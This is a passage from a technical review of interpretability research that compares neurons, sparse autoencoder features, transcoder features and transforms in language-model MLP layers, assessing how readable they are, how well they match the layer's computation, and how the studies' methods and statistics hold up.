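The test is also unbalanced. GPT-4o read a description and labelled 14 passages as active or inactive, and the score was the share it labelled correctly. Ye and colleagues report that only two of the 14 were active, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 12/14, or 0.86, higher than every average in the table. The score therefore depends mostly on how many inactive passages the judge wrongly labels active, and a 0.79 here is not comparable to 79% in the balanced tests of Paulo and colleagues.

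Finally, the random baseline seems to have used plain neurons, since it reproduces its layer's output exactly. Sparsifying might have raised its score too.

### Fifty components of each kind, read by hand

Ye and colleagues then read examples manually, which gives results that are easier to interpret. They picked 50 random components of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and collected the ten texts that activated each one most strongly, out of 200 million tokens of web text. One of them read all 200 sets in random order, without knowing which kind of component each set came from. They counted a pattern as superficial if it consisted of particular words, punctuation or digits, and as conceptual if it was a broader theme such as a topic or a sentiment.

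| Components | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | "now"; coasts |
| Sparsified neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | "the"; recipes |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 | "return" in code; countries and regions |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 | strings of letters and digits; college degrees |

The transcoder had 27 readable features, against 15 for the SAE. That is 54% and 30%, and the standard error of the difference is

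√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.096

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 43 percentage points. So the transcoder's lead is probably real, but it could be small or very large. Ten of the 12 additional readable features were superficial. For conceptual features alone the lead was 4 points, with a margin of 16 points either way.

The SAE features were readable about as often as the neurons, with 15 readable out of 50, compared with 14 for plain neurons and 18 for sparsified ones. These samples are too small to establish that the rates are equal. With 50 components of each kind, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 25 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It would need nearly 400 of each to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

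The interval of 5 to 43 points also doesn't cover uncertainty about the reader. All 200 judgements came from one person, who was also an author, and people differ a lot in how readily they see patterns, as the annotators of BERT's coordinates did. In blind readings, Dunefsky and colleagues found clear patterns in 76% of their SAE features, while the reader in this study found them in 30%. The studies used different models and SAEs, but a stricter standard may well account for part of the difference. Comparing rows within one table is therefore safer than comparing percentages between studies.

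The reading was also less blind for plain neurons than for the other kinds of component. In a separate task, an annotator tried to guess each component's origin from its examples, with 25% accuracy expected by chance. The guesses were right for 86% of the plain neurons but only 13% to 28% of the other kinds. The annotator recognised plain neurons by their small, uneven activation values, not by their subject matter. Someone who expected neurons to be unclear could have rated them lower without meaning to.

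The two studies differ on whether SAE or transcoder features are shallower. Dunefsky and colleagues counted 16 single-token features in the SAE and 6 in the transcoder, while Ye and colleagues counted 6 superficial features in the SAE and 16 in the transcoder. "Single-token" and "superficial" aren't identical categories, and one SAE reconstructed the layer's input while the other reconstructed its output, so neither result should count as a general fact about transcoders.

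### Shares and totals

An SAE or transcoder can have more readable features than a layer has readable neurons, even if the readable share is the same. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers choose how many features to train, while the model's architecture fixes the number of neurons. Layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, while the SAE and the transcoder had about 16,400 features each. If the samples are representative, about 2,600 of the neurons are readable, compared with about 4,900 of the SAE's features and 8,800 of the transcoder's.

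Some of those features may be near-copies of one another, or narrow fragments of one idea. Ye and colleagues measured one form of this, called absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S can fail to activate on "short". The absorption score, where lower is better, was 0.087 for the SAE, 0.025 for the transcoder and 0.000 for the neurons. This favours the neurons, but perhaps only weakly, since the random model also scored low, at 0.007.

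### Mostly different components

Similar scores might mean that a transcoder's features just duplicate the layer's neurons. To check this, Ye and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the output direction of every neuron in layer 13 and the decoder vector of every transcoder feature. They called a neuron or feature aligned if its highest similarity was above 0.9 and unaligned if it was below 0.3.

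| | Aligned | In between | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (9,216) | 527 (6%) | 4,909 (53%) | 3,780 (41%) |
| Transcoder features (16,384) | 527 (3%) | 5,022 (31%) | 10,835 (66%) |

They also read the examples for ten pairs at each level of similarity. Pairs with similarity below 0.3 almost never had matching examples, while more than 60% of pairs above 0.9 did. The second figure may not be closer to 100% partly because the comparison uses only output directions, while the examples depend on input directions.

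Most transcoder features therefore have no close counterpart among the neurons, but many are still readable. In a further reading of about 50 components per group, 14 of the unaligned transcoder features were conceptual, compared with 8 of the unaligned neurons and 16 of the aligned pairs. (The published counts for the unaligned transcoder features add up to only 43, though the percentage in the text implies 50.) Neurons aligned with a transcoder feature were also readable more often than unaligned neurons (23 of 50, compared with 9 of 50).

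A researcher who switches from neurons to a transcoder gets a largely different set of readable components. Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split mixed neurons into simpler parts, or that it may have learned features the layer doesn't have. The examples would look equally clear in either case.

### Why the two 2025 studies disagree

The claims in the two titles, that transcoders beat SAEs and that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAEs, are compatible because they compare different pairs. However, both studies compare transcoders with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and their automated results differ on the transcoders' lead.

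| On Gemma 2 2B | Paulo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE and transcoder | trained for the study | released earlier by Google |
| Type of transcoder | skip | plain |
| Number of features | 131,072 | about 16,400 |
| Features active per token | 32 | about 90 to 100 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 17% (layer 14) | 70% (layer 13) |
| Passages in the automated test | 50 active, 50 inactive | 2 active, 12 inactive |
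| Transcoder's lead in that test | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |

Any of these differences could have contributed. The choice of SAEs is an obvious possible cause, since the ones from Gemma Scope rebuilt the layer's output far better. But in Ye and colleagues' manual reading of the same Gemma Scope networks, the transcoder led by 24 points. The small lead in their automated test may therefore be due to the test rather than the networks.

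For neurons, the choice of examples probably matters most. Ye and colleagues' reader saw only the ten strongest texts for each component, which is where neurons are clearest. The 2024 pipeline can draw examples from the whole activation range, which makes it more likely that a neuron's different meanings will show up. When Shabalin and Piotrowski varied just this choice on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, neurons did worse than transcoder features only with examples from the whole range.

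The better choice therefore depends on what the examples are for. Neurons may be good enough for labeling the strongest activations in a layer, and they require no extra training. Transcoder features seem better for understanding everything a component responds to, at least in the models tested so far, the largest of which had only a few billion parameters.

Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for transforms, so there is no way yet to rank them against the other three.

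## Do features with clear examples match what the layer itself computes?

Some features with clear examples match what the layer computes, but the examples don't show which ones do. In the most closely checked transcoders, the features that best match the layer's computation are near-copies of its neurons. Many other features have clear examples too, but there is less evidence that the layer uses them, and that evidence depends on how researchers trained the transcoder.

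### Features of the activations and features of the model

SAE training rewards short descriptions of a vector, regardless of what the model does with that vector. An SAE can therefore find features of the activations (patterns in the vectors or in the text behind them) without finding features of the model (the units the model computes with).

A transcoder has more to go on, because it has to predict a layer's output from its input. But the sparsity penalty can still lead it astray. Suppose x₁ is 1 for Spanish text and x₂ is 1 for recipes, and both are otherwise 0. The layer handles the two separately: one neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and writes (1, 0), and another computes ReLU(x₂) and writes (0, 1). A transcoder could copy both neurons, or it could use these three features:

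- ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) writes (1, 0) and is active on Spanish text other than recipes.
- ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) writes (0, 1) and is active on recipes in other languages.
- ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) writes (1, 1) and is active on Spanish recipes.

The output is exactly right for all four kinds of text, and at most one feature is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours this version. The third feature would have clear examples, all of them Spanish recipes, even though the layer has no unit for Spanish recipes.

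In Olah's toy model of memorised inputs, such features appeared only when the transcoder's training penalised activity. They disappeared when he also penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's.

Interventions, a common reply to this worry, can only partly tell the two kinds of feature apart. If the model ignores a pattern, removing it from the vector shouldn't change the output, so this test works for patterns that the model doesn't use at all. It doesn't work for features that merge things the model uses separately. Removing the Spanish-recipe feature's contribution would take away both the language and the topic, so the output would change and the feature would seem to pass the test.

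Changing one property alone is more informative. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 on a Spanish recipe, the layer outputs (1.5, 1), but the transcoder outputs (2, 2).

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that correspond to single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector to the same neuron's output direction, where close means a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. The threshold isn't entirely arbitrary, because these features form a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders they examined.

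The table shows how much of the activity in 13 open-source transcoders comes from neuron features, at a threshold of 0.7. Two of the Gemma 3 models have two transcoders each, which differ in how many features are active per token.

| Transcoder for | Share of active features, first half of layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (fewer active) | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B (more active) | 46% | 52% |
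| Gemma 3 4B (fewer active) | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B (more active) | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 43% | 35% |

The share rises in 11 of the 13 and is more than half in seven. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and so less useful for a transcoder to copy, but they found that the early share depends on how training starts.

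In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 7% of the features in the sparser transcoder but 53% of the active ones, because they are active far more often than the others. This may be why Ye and colleagues, who counted every feature equally, found so few close matches in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who reads the features active on a particular passage will encounter neuron features much more often than one who samples features at random.

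The copies aren't exact. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron. If the feature mostly drops the neuron's weaker activations, that could help explain why neurons scored lower than transcoder features in the sort evaluation only when the passages came from the whole activation range.

### Which features match the layer's Jacobian?

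A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so researchers can compute it for some features and leave out the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features included | Similarity to the layer's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

Neuron features accounted for nearly all the agreement, and late layers of the 12B and 27B models gave similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the layer's most active neurons, using the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the similarity was then 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

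Neuron features score high partly by definition, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, and a feature with almost the same input and output directions as a neuron contributes almost the same term. The low score for the other features is more informative, because a feature that correctly combined several neurons would match several terms at once. The false Spanish-recipe feature has a similarity of 0.71 to its layer's Jacobian. A feature that merged n separate properties in the same way would score 1/√n, or about 0.32 for ten properties.

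The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested larger changes by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. The average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of network, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. In GPT-2, the largest difference between a layer's output and a transcoder's grew in later layers.

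The features may not be the cause of either result. Ladner and Althoff note that the model itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word replacements. Vectors in later layers are also often larger, so the absolute difference can grow even if the relative difference doesn't.

### Would a second training run find the same features?

If a feature reflects something in the layer, a second transcoder trained from different random starting weights should probably find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

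In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 features, roughly 20,400 recurred, including 12,600 neuron features. About 89% of neuron features recurred, compared with 3% of the others. Making the transcoder four times as wide added only 1,600 recurring features.

One reason is that many of the other features had changed little from their random starting values. The median similarity between their encoder vectors before and after training was 0.48, compared with close to zero for neuron features. The top-activating examples of the other features therefore depend partly on chance, though they can still be clear, as the tests with frozen random encoders showed.

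The result was different for transcoders with a JumpReLU function, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. At the same width, 67,000 features recurred, but the transcoder had only about 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the recurring features were not neuron features. In the one JumpReLU run for which Shabalin and Piotrowski had saved the starting weights, most active features had also moved far from those weights.

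This weakens their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer, especially since most of the 13 open-source transcoders use JumpReLU. They don't explain these other recurring features.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two transcoders trained on the same text can both learn a pattern that comes from the text rather than from the layer's computation. A feature that doesn't recur may still be accurate. If a property varies continuously, like a character's position in a line of text, two transcoders could divide it at different points and both describe it well.

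Reconstruction error isn't enough to determine which features are right. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, 92% of them ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. With 32 active features per token, the two starts left nearly the same share of variance unexplained, at 20.9% and 19.5%.

The pattern also appears in SAEs. In a pair trained on the same layer's output, 76% of the recurring features matched a neuron by a looser test.

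### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Some transcoder features respond to things that the layer has no single neuron for. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 word pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the component that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other. Then they checked whether this component's top-activating passage contained the pair.

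| Model | Components | Pair in the top example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | transcoder features, Matryoshka training | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | transcoder features, ordinary training | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |

(Matryoshka training requires the first few features to give a decent reconstruction even without the rest.)

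A component can carry information about a pair without its top example showing it. Probes on neurons detected the pairs with an average AUC of 0.988, but the neurons' top examples were about something else. The two Qwen transcoders also detected the pairs about equally well, so the difference in their top examples seems to come from the training method.

It is unclear whether the model has units for these pairs. Busigin and Pinter showed that early layers combine neighbouring tokens. But common phrases are also repeated inputs, which a transcoder can memorise to use fewer active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski are themselves unsure how far the model represents the pairs.

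Their other example is a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none of them is specific to red:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent", among other things.
- Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general.
- Neuron 10102 responds to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One of their transcoders has two features whose top examples contain only "red" and whose weights don't closely match any neuron. One has a decoder vector that is roughly

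0.68 × (neuron 5039) + 0.38 × (neuron 7405) + 0.15 × (neuron 10100) + 0.09 × (neuron 4137)

where each neuron stands for its output direction. This mixture has a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense, because a word that activates both the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron is probably "red".

Here a feature with clear examples seems to match something the layer does with several neurons together. This evidence comes from only one prompt, though, and a Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features in its graph for that prompt.

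### How far do these results reach?

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. The tests with repeated training runs used one layer of one model. They relied on automatic scores without a systematic human evaluation and looked only at strong activations on single tokens.

They mostly left out mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. These models have far more neurons, and each neuron may be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B, neurons had the right word pair in their top example 20.1% of the time, far more often than in the two ordinary models.

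Replacing whole layers provides another argument for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for their output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layers with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced each layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to matter little for the predictions. But the correction was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and the transcoders apparently were not.

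The main uncertainty is whether neurons are the right standard for judging features. If a layer computes in superposition, its true units are combinations of neurons, so a correct feature shouldn't match any single neuron. Testing this requires a model whose true units researchers already know.

### A model with known components

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a model with five layers and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also easy to interpret. A judge using descriptions written from their top examples classified new passages correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

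The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron, they found the learned vector most similar to the neuron's output direction, then averaged these similarities.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the neurons' output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Reconstruction error (share of the output's size) | 1.0% | 3.8% |

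For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional space would be about 0.24.

The SAE could have learned the neurons' output directions as its decoder vectors, because the layer's output has exactly the form that an SAE assumes. Training instead found a different set of vectors that still reconstructed the output with an error below 4%. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are the ones the layer itself computes.

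The transcoder might have had an unfair advantage because it had the same form as the layer, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of active features and other ways of choosing them. The transcoder's similarity was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's. But it was still well below 1, even though the small model was designed to make recovery easy.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in a real layer. They trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new layer had the same design and number of neurons as the original, but it reproduced only 73% of the original neurons.

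Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to show how neurons could become the wrong units. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which had separate neurons in the sparse layer.

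If real layers are compressed in this way, checking whether a feature matches a single neuron is the wrong way to test it. The experiment shows that compression can produce such neurons, but it doesn't show how much of a real model is compressed this way.

### Circuits made of neurons

Even polysemantic neurons can help trace how a model reaches an answer, because the other neurons active on the same text narrow down what each one is doing. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour. They set each neuron outside the set to its average activation and checked whether the model still showed the behaviour.

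Their measurements suggest that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features were unfair to neurons. Many had treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, and circuits built from those entries were about 100 times as large as circuits built from actual hidden units. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features.

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions in a database Choi and colleagues had built from top-activating examples. The 23 fell into six groups, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

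Changing a group's activity usually had the effect its label implied. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The exception was the group for the general idea of a state, where the change didn't affect the top answer.

One neuron in layer 23 had the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The examples gave a good idea of when the neuron was active, and the intervention showed that it helps turn a state into its capital.

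A circuit of neurons needs no separate argument that its units belong to the layer, but it is hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The 23 neurons were selected for having clear descriptions, so they don't show how interpretable the other 234 are.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can match every layer's output and still misrepresent the order of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer toy model that takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes

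(a differs from b) and (c differs from d)

The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without any active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, including one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the statement true. These features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

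The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in that layer would add more. The lookup features would have perfectly consistent examples, but someone reading them would conclude that the second layer did nothing with the first layer's results.

The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In two cross-layer transcoders for small models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that a particular circuit is wrong.

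### Neurons, features or transforms?

Neurons are a better starting point for reading late layers than their reputation suggests, provided the reader treats positive and negative activations separately and looks beyond the strongest examples. A neuron is part of the layer even if its description is wrong or incomplete. Early layers are harder to read this way, judging by the word pairs.

Transcoder features are more useful when a neuron's examples are mixed, as in the "red" case. A researcher can compare the feature's weights with those of the neurons without using any text. If the feature matches one neuron, that neuron's examples will show which weaker activations the feature leaves out. If it matches a small group of neurons, the researcher can change their activity together and see whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. If it matches neither, the feature may still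 be real, but its clear examples are weak evidence about the layer. SAE features warrant even more caution because the SAE recovered known components poorly.

Transforms have a possible advantage here, because one matrix can stand for many neurons. In an MLP layer with a ReLU, the Jacobian on a given token is

J = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, summed over the active neurons

where kᵢ and vᵢ are a neuron's input and output directions. If a group of neurons always switched on together, a single transform could represent the whole group, with a matrix equal to the group's part of this sum.

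MOLTs matched the layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did in tests by Lindsey and colleagues, but the score covers all active transforms at once. For transcoders, splitting the overall score revealed that nearly all the agreement came from neuron features. Researchers could split a MOLT's score in the same way, compare its matrices with groups of neurons, and check whether the same transforms recur in a second training run. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests, so it is still unknown whether a transform with clear examples, such as the one for Spanish text, corresponds to anything the layer does.
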